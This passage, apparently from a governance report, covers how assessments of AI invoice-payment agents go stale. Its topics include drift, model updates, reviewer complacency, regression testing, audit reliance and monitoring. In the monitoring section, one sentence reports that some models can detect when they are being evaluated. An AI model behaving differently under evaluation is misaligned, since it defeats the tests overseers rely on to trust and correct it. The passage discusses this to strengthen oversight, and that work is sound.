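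A few months later, an administrator lets the agent edit supplier records so that it can correct outdated addresses. The same login can also change bank details, so the agent may now treat a misread account number as an update and save it. Every later payment to that supplier then goes to the wrong account. If the supplier sends 40 invoices a month at $800 each, a single misreading can misdirect $32,000 in a month. The model still misreads one account number in a thousand, so repeating the accuracy test would show no change.

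The standard exposure calculation would miss this as well if the company kept counting misread invoices, because one error now affects many payments.

Such changes are routine on shared platforms. Hsu and colleagues describe a platform at the payments company Stripe that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and lets teams create and modify their own agents continuously. They point out that a fault in a shared component, such as a login template with too many rights, would appear in every agent at once. An invoice agent could therefore change without its owner changing anything or knowing that somebody else had.

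The software around a model can affect its behaviour too. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat window with what they assumed was the same model, reached through the programming interface. OpenAI's documentation supports that assumption, but the researchers could not verify it. Negative behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the programming interface, while the chat version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. If the models were the same, a company that moves its agent from one software environment to another may get different behaviour from a model it has already tested.

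### New inputs and new right answers

Data can change in two ways. In *data drift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In *concept drift*, the correct answer changes, although the input may look the same as before.

At the invoice company, data drift could begin with the purchase of a smaller firm whose suppliers send photographed invoices. Suppose the process gets 4 percent of photographed invoices wrong and 0.3 percent of all others. If 5 percent of invoices are photographs, the overall error rate is

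0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.3% = 0.485%

which is just within the 0.5 percent limit. If the share of photographs rises to 15 percent, the rate becomes

0.15 × 4% + 0.85 × 0.3% = 0.855%

and wrong payments rise from about 10 to 17 a day at the same volume. The process is as good at reading each kind of invoice as it was at launch.

As an example of concept drift, suppose the company negotiates a 3 percent discount with a supplier from 1 July, but nobody updates the price in the order system. The supplier also forgets the discount and sends the usual $800 invoice. That amount was correct through June, but the company now owes $776. The agent pays $800 because the invoice matches the order. A check for unfamiliar inputs would miss the error because the invoice looks normal. Old test cases would also miss it because their answer key still contains $800.

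The company needs different evidence to detect each kind of drift. It can notice an increase in photographed invoices from the incoming invoices alone, but it has to compare payments with the contract to discover the missed discount.

### Zillow Offers

Unpredictable data proved costly for Zillow Offers, a business through which the US property website Zillow bought, renovated and resold homes. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for.

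On an earnings call the same day, chief executive Rich Barton said that the business depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead, and that Zillow had tested its ability to do this beforehand with historical data and countless simulations (Zillow Group, 2021). Zillow aimed to stay within 2 percent of breaking even on each home, but it made 5.76 percent in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5 and 7 percent in the fourth.

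The second-quarter profit was already almost three times the upper limit. Zillow had underestimated prices in a rising market, which happened to increase its profit. The excess was evidence that the forecasts were less accurate than planned, but a company that investigates only losses would have treated it as a success.

Barton blamed the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. This resembles concept drift, since a house with the same features could have a very different resale price a few months later. Past data could not show how well the forecasts would work under conditions that had never occurred. Barton said it would be naive to assume that such disruptions would not happen again.

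The delay before Zillow learned the resale price made the problem worse. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, so it was committing money much faster than it was checking its earlier forecasts against sale prices. Shortages of renovation workers lengthened the delay, giving prices more time to move.

Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to the SEC, states that the company priced homes using in-person evaluations as well as algorithms, so the software was not the only influence on what Zillow paid. It reports a write-down of $407.9 million for the full year. It also states that Zillow's upgraded public estimate of home values, the Zestimate, had a median error of only 2.65 percent for homes on the market. But the Zestimate estimates a home's current value, so its accuracy doesn't show that a model can forecast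 the price months later.

Shareholders who sued Zillow give another explanation. They allege that managers added up to 7 percent to the algorithm's offers to catch up with competitors, according to court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. On a $400,000 home, an extra 7 percent costs $28,000 even if the forecast is perfect. The shareholders also claim that Zillow cut contractors' pay, which drove many away and contributed to the backlog.

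An earlier order in the case, W.D. Wash.'s *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), recounts a seemingly conflicting allegation that a programme launched in some markets in February 2021 took the initial offer from the Zestimate and removed the pricing expert from that step. Both accounts could be true, since Zillow could have reduced human judgement on individual homes while managers raised prices across the board. Zillow argued on appeal that it did not reveal the manual price increases until after the closure, which suggests that it does not dispute that they happened. In September 2025, the appeals court allowed the shareholders to sue as a group but did not decide whether their claims were true.

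Market data are consistent with the explanation that conditions changed, but they don't prove it. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for homes between $250,000 and $500,000, the range where Zillow seemed most active. Annual growth in the number sold peaked at 48 percent in May 2021 and then fell to about 3 percent. The filings establish that Zillow could not forecast prices well enough for its business. They don't separate losses caused by the forecasting model from losses caused by managers' decisions, so the case is weak evidence for the popular claim that an algorithm bought houses unchecked.

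### The same error rate at a larger scale

Growth can make an assessment obsolete even if the error rate stays the same. The invoice company accepted an error rate of 0.5 percent when it received 2,000 invoices a day and expected to find a systematic error within 30 days. Two years later, it receives 6,000 invoices a day, and because the accounting team has hardly grown, finding a systematic error takes 60 days.

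| Invoices a day | Detection lag | Wrong payments before discovery | Full value at $800 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 days | 300 | $240,000 |
| 6,000 | 30 days | 900 | $720,000 |
| 2,000 | 60 days | 600 | $480,000 |
| 6,000 | 60 days | 1,800 | $1.44 million |

Volume tripled and the lag doubled, so exposure rose sixfold. Volume and lag are likely to rise together, because more payments bring more supplier complaints, and the same accountants need longer to work through them. The original claim covered at most 2,500 payments and $2 million a day, so it no longer covers the company's payments. But if the company raised the software limits a little at a time, nobody may have rechecked the calculation behind them.

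Growth also leaves less time for each review. At 6,000 payments a day, ten clerks have 30 seconds per payment instead of 90, so the catch rate measured in the seeded-error test may no longer apply.

### The people who check

Reviewers can stop checking carefully even if their instructions stay the same. If a better model reduces the error rate from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, a clerk who reviews 200 payments a day sees one wrong payment a week instead of one a day. Approving payments without reading them then seems safe almost every time, and the clerk gets less practice at recognising mistakes.

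A better model can therefore lead to more wrong payments. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, but the share of errors that clerks catch falls from 75 to 40 percent. The share of payments that go out wrong is then

0.25% × 0.60 = 0.15%

compared with 0.125 percent before, so the final result is slightly worse even though the agent makes half as many errors. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't carry over an old catch rate when it changes the model.

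In February 2026, Anthropic published the best recent measurements of how approval habits change. They come mainly from Claude Code, its programming agent, which asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 40 percent for those with at least 750 sessions. In the terms used here, many had moved from *approval first* to *override possible*.

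Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that these users tended to step in when something seemed unusual. They may have replaced routine approvals with closer attention to the cases that needed it, which could be a sensible use of their time.

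The comparison doesn't show exactly how much any one person changed. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, and more cautious users may have stopped using it earlier. Anthropic also notes, in text reproduced by The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may simply have adjusted a strict default setting to suit their preferences.

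The results also don't transfer easily to payments. A programmer watches one task and can often restore the previous version of a file, whereas a payment clerk has thousands of unrelated items and cannot take back a payment once the bank has sent it. Programmers can give an agent more freedom by changing the approval setting, which leaves a record, but a clerk who stops reading the items has the same effect without changing any setting. Anthropic's figures support the expectation that people give a familiar agent more freedom, but they don't measure how quickly payment clerks stop checking carefully.

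Staff turnover also makes an assessment out of date, but more slowly. The clerks who took part in the trials had matched invoices by hand for years and knew which suppliers often billed twice. If half of them leave, their replacements may only ever have reviewed the agent's proposals. The number of reviewers would be the same, but fewer of them could work out the right amount without the agent, which they need to do both when checking its proposals and during an outage.

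### The rules change

When tax, accounting or payment rules change, a previously correct answer can become wrong on the date the change takes effect. The company usually gets advance notice of these changes, so it can prepare for them.

Preparation can still be difficult because the old and new rules may apply at the same time. Suppose a state raises its sales tax from 6 to 6.5 percent for goods delivered from 1 January. The correct tax on an $800 purchase rises from $48 to $52. An invoice that arrives on 10 January should use the old rate if the goods came in December and the new rate if they came in January. A model that relies on past invoices, or on tax rates learned in training, may keep accepting $48 for both. The company also has to update its test cases, or the agent will fail a rerun for applying the new rate.

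A new accounting standard can have a similar effect. If it requires the company to record a type of software cost as an asset instead of an expense, last year's entries remain right for last year but become bad examples for the agent to follow.

Changes to payment rules can affect the autonomy level directly. The clerks' override depends on the bank receiving one file a day. If the bank starts executing each payment as soon as the agent submits it, the clerks no longer have time to stop one. Payment release would then be unattended in practice, although the company had assigned it *override possible* and the agent worked as before.

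The standards for assessing AI can also change. In April 2026, the US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk, SR 26-2. Hsu and colleagues note that it does not cover generative or agentic AI. A bank that relied on model risk guidance to review its AI agents may need another basis for those reviews.

### When the restriction is out of date

A company can also keep a restriction long after it has stopped being useful. Suppose the exceptions agent makes 200 proposals a day and gets 4 percent of them wrong. Clerks spend three minutes checking each one, or ten hours a day, and find eight errors if they catch them all. If a new model gets only 0.3 percent wrong, the same ten hours prevent an average of 0.6 errors a day. That is almost 17 hours of work per error, which is hard to justify if a typical mistake overpays a supplier by $80.

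This argument works for restrictions that exist because the AI makes frequent mistakes. It's much weaker for the treasurer's approval of payments above $25,000, because a single error could be very expensive and the money may be impossible to recover. A better model also can't take over a manager's personal responsibility for a review. The company therefore needs to know why it imposed a restriction before relaxing it.

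An autonomy assessment also needs evidence about the specific task, because models improve unevenly. Chen and colleagues found that between March and June 2023, GPT-4 got better at questions that required several pieces of knowledge, but its accuracy on prime numbers fell sharply. Customers could not have predicted from a supplier's announcement of a better model whether it would do better or worse on their own tasks.

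Anthropic concludes from its measurements that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. Its longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, without jumps at new model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that existing models had unused ability. But sessions would also lengthen steadily if users had become less cautious, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first explanation because it sells the agent. Deciding between the two would require data on how often the longer sessions went wrong, not just how long they lasted.

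## Which changes require a new assessment, and how much must be retested?

The invoice company cannot repeat every test after every change. Establishing the correct answers for 598 invoices takes an accountant about 100 hours, and testing the safeguards takes more time. If correcting one word in the agent's instructions meant repeating every test, staff would soon stop making improvements or stop reporting them. But the assessment would soon stop matching the process in use if no change led to a retest.

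### Calendar, change or expiry

Many companies review their controls once a year, which is easy to schedule and prove. If a new model version arrives the day after a review and causes ten additional wrong payments a day, the company will make about 3,650 of them before the next review, unless something else reveals the fault first. In a year without changes, the company spends just as much on the review and finds nothing.

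Companies can respond faster if they review the process after each material change. COSO wants them to re-evaluate the risk before a change affects operations, including changes made by vendors, and to update their risk registers then instead of waiting for the annual review. This policy fails when nobody notices the change or recognises it as material, and the team that wants a change has a reason to call it minor. Some changes also happen without a change request, for example when suppliers start sending photographed invoices or clerks stop reading what they approve.

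With automatic lapse, the permission ends unless somebody renews it. Hsu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an institution could revoke a Profile every N days unless the owner re-asserts or re-validates it. A forgotten review then stops the process instead of letting it continue. But an owner who can re-assert the claim with a signature may sign every month without checking it. A lapse also doesn't catch a fault that begins on the second day of the period. And if the assessment expires at month-end while the owner is on holiday, the company must either leave suppliers unpaid or improvise an extension. It should decide beforehand that payments will need prior approval after a lapse, and which clerks will approve them.

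The best policy combines a review after each material change with automatic lapse of the assessment. The review deals quickly with changes the company knows about, and the lapse limits how long an unnoticed change can go unexamined. The calendar is then useful only for starting the renewal before the assessment lapses.

The company can use its exposure to choose the validity period, after which the assessment lapses. Suppose an unnoticed deterioration adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, causing two more wrong payments a day, together worth $1,600. These extra payments would reach a gross limit of $50,000 in about 31 days. Hsu and colleagues also use one month in both of their detailed examples, or less if a material change comes first, but they don't explain the choice.

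Repeating the 598-case test every month would take 1,200 hours a year, well over half of an accountant's working time, so a monthly renewal has to be lighter. Each month, the owner could compare the settings with the inventory, check the clerks' workload and review the errors found that month, then repeat the full test once or twice a year. However, the lighter renewal will often miss a rise as small as 0.1 points.

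### Void, partly retested or unaffected

The Profile includes an invalidation list, which specifies in advance which changes void the assessment, which require a partial retest, and which have no effect. Software can read the list, so a change can trigger an agent's suspension without a meeting. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a vendor releases a new model version for a bank's payment-exceptions agent. The change matches an entry on the list, so the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee sees the suspension in the inventory the same day.

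According to the draft, these changes normally void a Profile: a new domain, a class of action with more serious consequences, the removal of a critical control, a new owner, new delegation paths between agents, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that can alter tested behaviour. The draft doesn't specify how much retesting these changes require, and Hsu and colleagues list the choice between a full and a limited retest as an open research question. The table applies their three outcomes to the invoice company.

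| Change | Effect on the assessment | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void | Past cases with both versions, a fresh sample, every floor, the clerks' catch rate |
| Login gains the right to edit supplier records | Void | Everything the new right can affect, unless the company removes it |
| Clerks can no longer stop a queued payment | Void | The replacement control; until then, approval first |
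| First payments to suppliers in Canada | Void for those payments | Canadian invoices, taxes, currency and bank details |
| Volume triples to 6,000 a day | Void above the claimed 2,500 | Exposure, processing times, the clerks' catch rate at the new workload |
| New head of accounts payable | Void until the new owner signs | Nothing, if the settings still match the inventory |
| New bank interface, still one file at five | Partial retest | Value limits, stops, duplicate files, shutdown, log |
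| Value limit rises from $25,000 to $50,000 | Partial retest | Invoices in the new range, the limit itself, exposure |
| Reworded instructions for the exceptions agent | Partial retest | Past exceptions and attempts at prohibited actions |
| Half of the reviewing clerks leave | Partial retest | Seeded-error test and payment stops with the new team |
| New search tool for purchase orders | Partial retest | The exceptions process from invoice to proposed payment |
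| Value limit falls to $10,000 | No effect on the agent's results | Only whether the treasurer can handle the additional approvals |
| New company logo on the clerks' screen | No effect | Nothing |

A process may not continue at its assigned level when its assessment is void. During a partial retest, the process can keep running while the affected part is on hold. For example, the old $25,000 limit stays in force until the process passes its tests on larger invoices.

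Most of the test results can still be usable after an assessment becomes void. If volume triples but the mix of invoices stays the same, the measured error rate still applies, while the exposure calculation and the clerks' catch rate do not. Zheng and colleagues separate capability from permission, which lets an organisation move a system from advice to supervised action, or back, without assessing its capability again. A new model, however, requires new evidence of what the system can do, even if the company's view of acceptable risk has not changed.

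The reworded instructions are the most debatable entry. New wording can change the behaviour that was tested, so a strict reading of the draft would void the assessment. A partial retest seems defensible for the exceptions agent because a clerk approves each of its proposals. The same rewording in the payment-release agent, which acts without prior approval, should void the assessment.

Some entries also depend on details that a change request may leave out. If the new bank interface executes each payment immediately, the clerks can no longer override it and the assessment is void. If the redesign of the clerks' screen also moves the supplier's account number to a second page, it could lower their catch rate. Someone other than the person who wants the change should therefore classify it.

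### When many processes share a component

To know which tests to repeat, the company needs a dependency record, which lists the components each assessment relies on. For the exceptions agent, these would include the model version, the instructions, the search tool, the login template, the price list and any other agent whose output it receives. COSO calls a similar record an AI "bill of materials" and wants it to be detailed enough to support an investigation or an audit.

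Suppose the company has 40 agents. Three use the search tool for purchase orders, and all 40 get their access rights from one login template. A new search tool would require retesting three agents, while a change to the template would require retesting all 40, which would take 80 working days at two days per agent. The company can reduce this work by first testing the template, for instance by trying every prohibited action with a login created from it. It would then need to test each agent only for the effects that depend on that agent's task.

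A material change to a platform on which teams build many agents voids the claim about the platform and every Profile that refers to that claim. To limit the effect of smaller changes, Hsu and colleagues want the platform to track dependencies precisely enough that an update to one shared skill affects only the agents that depend on it directly. That test is too narrow for a chain of agents. For example, the payment-release agent doesn't use the search tool, but it pays amounts that the exceptions agent worked out with that tool. The dependency record therefore has to show which agents use another agent's output, as well as which components each agent uses.

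*RAGFlip* (2026) measures how often such a fault changes the final answer. It replaces the keyword search that finds passages for a question-answering model with each of three newer methods, and looks at cases where the newer method missed a relevant passage that the keyword search had found. A right answer became wrong in only 15 to 21 percent of these cases, depending on the method, mainly because the model had already been answering the other questions wrongly. Among the questions it had answered correctly, 76 of 79 answers became wrong. A test of the search tool alone would have greatly overstated the number of new wrong answers, and would not have shown that losing a relevant passage nearly always spoiled a correct answer. The invoice company should count wrong payment proposals, then use the search results to explain them.

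### Keeping the old version while testing the new one

A company can prevent some unexpected model changes by version pinning, or having its software always request one dated model version instead of the newest one. The company then chooses when to switch, until the supplier retires the old version.

A company can stay pinned to a version only until the supplier retires it, so it needs to finish assessing the replacement before that date. Suppose the supplier gives 90 days' notice. If the tests take two weeks, repairs to the instructions four weeks and a parallel run another four, the company needs 70 days, leaving 20 to spare. If it waits a month before starting, it will still be testing when the old version is retired. In that case, each payment should require approval before it is made until the new version has passed.

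Pinning a model version gives a company time to test but doesn't replace the test. The software that runs the model can still change, and a company that skips several versions has to deal with all their differences at once.

The usual tool is a regression test, which reruns earlier test cases after a change to find what no longer works. The invoice company would include ordinary past cases, the rare situations its testers built, every floor, and each serious error found since launch. The company has to run the test with its own instructions, because they affect the result. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares successive versions of models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. For nearly all model families, new versions lost far more of the previously correct judgements under one set of instructions than under another.

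A regression test can show that the new version is worse than the old one, but it cannot replace the fresh sample. The project team knows the old cases, so only unseen invoices can show that the error rate is below the limit.

### A paired comparison on 1,000 cases

Suppose the company gives 1,000 past exceptions to both versions of the exceptions agent, with the following result.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
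|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 942 | 18 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 10 |

The old version made 40 errors and the new one made 28, so the error rate falls from 4.0 to 2.8 percent. Because both versions handled the same cases, the company can use a paired comparison. This comparison depends on the 48 cases that only one version got right, since both versions got 942 of the other cases right and 10 wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of the 48 would be equally likely to favour either one, and the average split would be 24 to 24.

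McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b for the errors fixed and c for the new errors, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

The result is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 8 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in error rate runs from an increase of 0.2 percentage points to a decrease of 2.6 points. The new version is probably better, but the test doesn't rule out that it is slightly worse.

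With the same proportions, the result would reach the threshold at about 1,280 cases. The company would need about 2,600 cases to have an 80 percent chance of reaching it if the true improvement is this large, and it would have to choose that number before seeing any results.

The method can save a lot of checking because it uses only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the company runs both versions on 10,000 current exceptions and their proposals differ on 500, an accountant can examine only those 500, which takes about 83 hours instead of nearly 1,700. The comparison can show which version is better but not how good either one is, because it doesn't reveal errors that both versions make in the same way.

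### Why the 18 new errors need inspection

McNemar's test counts every error equally, so even a result well past the 5 percent threshold doesn't show that the new version loses less money. Suppose each of the 30 old errors overpaid a supplier by $80, for a total of $2,400. Fifteen of the new errors also cost $80 each, but the other three are duplicate payments of $9,000 invoices, which brings the total to $28,200. The new version would make 12 fewer errors on these cases but lose the company $25,800 more.

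Reading the 18 cases can also reveal a pattern. If 12 of them come from one supplier's credit notes, the company can send those notes to a clerk and use the new version for everything else. If one is an attempt at a prohibited action, the new version fails. The clerks need to see the cases too, because they have learned where the old version tends to go wrong and may not look for new kinds of mistakes.

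The new version may not have caused all 18 errors, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The company can estimate how many are due to chance by running the old version on the 1,000 cases again. If ten answers change from right to wrong without any update, about ten of the 18 could also be due to chance. Running each of the 18 cases several times with both versions would separate the lasting errors from the occasional ones.

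Inspection would be less work if some signal could identify the broken cases in advance. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for one in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied five updates within model families, plus a larger jump between two generations of Llama, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each also led to wrong answers on questions the old version had answered correctly. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new ones failed on 17 to 40 of these.

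One example resembles a bookkeeping mistake. A teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The old model correctly calculated weekly income of $7,425. The newer one gave $2,925, the total if the weekday classes are counted once instead of five times.

Sheng and Lu then tested whether the new model's confidence, or the difference between the two models' outputs, could predict which answers would break. No signal worked best for every task and update. On the larger set of multiple-choice questions, confidence distinguished a broken answer from an intact one 82 to 85 percent of the time, but only if the researchers knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to 59 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

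They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of the questions back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. The researchers used only small models whose internal workings they could inspect, so the rates may not apply to a large hosted model. A company that uses a hosted model can see even less of the information these signals require, so reading the errors is more important.

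If the new version performs badly, returning to the old one is another change. In the 1,000 cases, going back would remove 18 errors and bring back 30. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* similarly reports that reverting a successful upgrade can break substantially more judgements than the upgrade did. The company may also have adapted its instructions to the new version, so it should test switching back before it needs to.

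### Why auditors can skip a test that AI owners cannot

The PCAOB's AS 2201 uses the term benchmarking for an auditor's reliance on earlier tests of an unchanged automated control. The first test sets a baseline. In later years, the auditor verifies that the control has not changed since that first test and keeps testing the general controls around it.

AS 2201 sets no fixed date for a new baseline. The timing depends on factors such as the strength of the IT controls, the changes made and the consequences of an error. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) writes that three years is generally considered appropriate, with a new baseline after significant configuration changes. The Profile's examples use a much shorter validity period of one month.

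Three years may be reasonable for the invoice company's fixed price rule. The auditor can submit one invoice within the 2 percent tolerance and one outside it, and the same code will treat them the same way next year. Almost every step of the argument has problems when applied to a hosted language model.

The premise that one test of an entirely automated control can stand for many later operations is weak when the control uses a language model. The model may handle the same invoice differently on two runs, so one successful test provides little evidence about the next operation, even if nothing has changed.

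The auditor must then establish that nothing has changed. For ordinary software, AS 2201 suggests using a report that shows when the programs in use were compiled. The customer of a hosted model sees only a version name and has to trust that the supplier hasn't changed the system behind it. Rerunning old cases helps, but 1,000 unchanged results can rule out only changes that affect more than about 0.3 percent of cases.

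AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially effective for purchased software when program changes are very unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. Customers can't modify a hosted model either, but the supplier can change it without installing anything at the customer's site, so the restriction on customers doesn't assure an auditor that the model is unchanged.

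The company can run some of the general controls itself. It can restrict who edits the agent's instructions, keep every earlier version and require approval for changes. The supplier is responsible for the controls over changes to the model itself. When an outside firm's service forms part of a company's financial controls, AS 2201 allows the auditor to rely on a report by that firm's own auditor, provided the report includes tests of whether the controls worked and not only a description of them. If much time has passed since the period the report covers, the company's auditor also has to find out what has changed since. For the invoice company, such a report would help only if it covered changes to the model and the software that runs it.

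Even an unchanged control can stop working when its data change. In an example from AS 2201, a control designed for positive amounts fails once credits with negative amounts appear in the file. An auditor can find that assumption by reading the rule, but nobody can list all the assumptions a language model has learned about invoices, so the company has to keep testing the model on new invoices.

Running a model on the company's own servers would make one of these premises true, because technicians could prove that the model's files are identical to the tested copy. The model's answers could still vary between runs, and the invoices would still change. The auditor therefore needs fresh evidence of the model's performance each year but can keep the older baseline for the price rule.

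### Changes approved in advance, and changes too small to notice

Some changes happen so often that a separate decision for each would be wasteful. The company can approve them in advance if it states what may change and by how much, which test must come first, who checks the result and how to undo the change. For example, it might let the accounts team set the price tolerance anywhere between 1 and 2 percent, after testing both ends of the range and checking that nothing unexpected happens in between. Rewording the exceptions agent's instructions could also qualify if the new wording passes the regression test and breaches no floor, and if an accountant has read every new error.

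COSO gives a stricter example for an AI system that posts reconciled entries automatically when its confidence in a match reaches a set threshold. Any change to the threshold requires approval from several people, a record in a log, sampling of the entries posted afterwards and regular monitoring. These controls suit the threshold because it determines how many entries go to a person, and lowering it slightly could let hundreds of doubtful ones through.

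Advance approval becomes risky when changes combine. In the first stage of its release, the company allowed 200 payments a day of up to $1,000 each, for a daily maximum of $200,000. Raising the limit per payment to $5,000 increases that maximum to $1 million, and raising the number of payments to 2,000 instead increases it to $2 million. If two teams each make one of these changes, within the approved range for that change, the maximum becomes $10 million, so the advance approval also has to limit the daily total.

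Small changes can add up in the same way over time. If a rule exempts any increase of up to 10 percent from review, eight 10 percent increases can raise the $25,000 limit to about $53,600 without a single review. Someone who wants to avoid a review can also split a large change into exempt steps. The company can prevent both by measuring each change from the last assessed value. The first increase, to $27,500, would then be exempt, but a second 10 percent increase would require a review.

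Accuracy is harder to protect. Suppose the payment process starts with an error rate of 0.3 percent and each small adjustment adds 0.05 percentage points. The fifth adjustment takes the rate past the 0.5 percent limit. On 1,000 test cases, each adjustment adds half an error on average, so a comparison with the previous version will almost never detect the increase. After ten adjustments the rate is 0.8 percent, even though each adjustment passed its regression test.

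The company should therefore also compare each new version with the one it originally assessed. It can do this even after the supplier retires that model, as long as it has kept the old answers. Ten adjustments add about five errors per 1,000 cases. Random variation could still hide that increase in a test of 1,000 cases, but it is unlikely to hide the roughly 50 extra errors in a test of 10,000. Because few companies will run 10,000 cases after every adjustment, the invoice company could also cap the number of small changes, for example at five, and require a fresh sample before the sixth.

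## How is deterioration noticed between reviews?

If the invoice agent overpays a supplier today, the supplier may return the money next month, or keep it and say nothing. It takes even longer to learn whether a credit decision was right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bank that expects 5 of 100 new borrowers to default within a year cannot compare that forecast with the result until the year is over. If the bank approves 1,000 loans a month, it will have approved 12,000 by the time it knows how the first month's loans turned out. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

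In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes how correct answers in many fields often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. The report collects problems but doesn't test solutions. Until the correct answers arrive, a company has to work with signals that are usually either quick or reliable, but not both.

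### Fast signals and reliable ones

| Signal | Usual delay | Reliability | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test cases, rerun daily | Hours | High for changes in the model or software | Contain no new kinds of invoice and no new correct answers |
| Clerks' edits and rejections | Hours | Low, unless tests show that the clerks really check | Also fall when clerks stop reading |
| Random sample checked by an accountant | One or two days | High | Small increases in errors take weeks to show |
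| Reconciliation with bank and supplier records | A day to a month | High for missing, repeated or altered payments | Misses a wrong price that both sides recorded |
| Supplier complaints | Weeks | Low | Few suppliers report an overpayment |
| Final outcomes, such as audits and loan defaults | Months or years | Highest | Arrive too late to limit the loss |

Fixed test cases take little work because an accountant has to establish the answers only once. Suppose the invoice company runs 200 old invoices through a copy of the process every morning. If the supplier changes the model overnight and 1 percent of answers change, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of the 200 test answers will change. A few answers may change from day to day anyway, so the company first needs several weeks of results to know how much change is normal. The test invoices should also look like real ones, because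 Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

A sudden rise in the clerks' rejections is a useful early warning. A fall means little without a new seeded-error test.

Silence from suppliers is also weak evidence, even if the company asks for feedback. One workshop participant told NIST that people tend to ignore automated requests unless they are unhappy.

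### Have the inputs changed?

Banks can't wait a year to find out whether a credit model still works, so they check whether today's applicants resemble the people in the data used to build it. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the cases into categories and compares each category's share now, p, with its share in a reference period, q:

PSI = sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

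If nothing has changed, the index is zero. Every shift between categories raises it.

The invoice company can apply it to the photographed invoices that arrived after it bought a smaller firm. Their share rose from 5 to 15 percent, and the share of all other invoices fell from 95 to 85 percent:

(0.15 − 0.05) × ln(0.15 / 0.05) + (0.85 − 0.95) × ln(0.85 / 0.95) = 0.110 + 0.011 = 0.121

By convention, an index below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value suggests that the bank may need to rebuild the model. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the name and the thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis, and call the thresholds arbitrary because they do not depend on the number of cases. They simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes. With 50 cases in ten categories, the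 index reached 0.25 in 23.6 percent of the datasets even though the population had not changed. If the invoice company calculated the index separately for each small supplier, many of its alarms would therefore be due to chance.

With 500 cases and a moderate change in the population, the index reached 0.25 in only 0.03 percent of datasets. The true index was 0.10, which on Lewis's scale calls for an investigation but not a new model, so this result is weaker evidence against the convention than it seems.

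An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness, since it can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. The change is highly statistically significant, but hardly any bank would consider it important.

A bigger problem for the invoice company is that the index doesn't measure errors. The increase in photographed invoices raised the error rate from 0.485 to 0.855 percent, over the 0.5 percent limit, while the index only reached the range for investigation. The error rate passes the limit once photographs make up 5.4 percent of invoices, when the index is about 0.0003.

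Inputs can also shift harmlessly. If electronic invoices, which are easier to read, rise from 20 to 50 percent of all invoices, the index jumps to 0.42 while the error rate probably falls. If the correct answer changes but the invoices don't, as with the discount that nobody entered in the order system, the index stays at zero however many payments are wrong.

Two shifts in different characteristics can cancel out in an average, so a bank that watches only the average predicted risk may miss both. The formula also breaks down when a category is empty in one of the two periods, for example when a new invoice format arrives, so the company should count new formats separately.

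Potgieter and colleagues propose a replacement that tests whether any category's share has moved by more than an amount chosen in advance. This is a better starting point because the company can base that amount on the consequences of a shift. It could tolerate an increase of only 0.4 percentage points in the share of photographed invoices. Chance alone typically moves that share by about half a point on a single day, so the company would have to average several weeks of invoices, or send all photographed invoices to a clerk until the process reads them better.

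### A running total of sampled errors

Someone has to look for errors to find out whether they have increased. Suppose an accountant checks 100 randomly chosen payments a day against the original invoices, orders and contracts. The accountant will find an average of 0.5 errors a day if the error rate is 0.5 percent, and two a day if it rises to 2 percent. One day's result is weak evidence of a change, because 13 percent of days at the higher rate have no errors and 9 percent of days at the lower rate have two or more.

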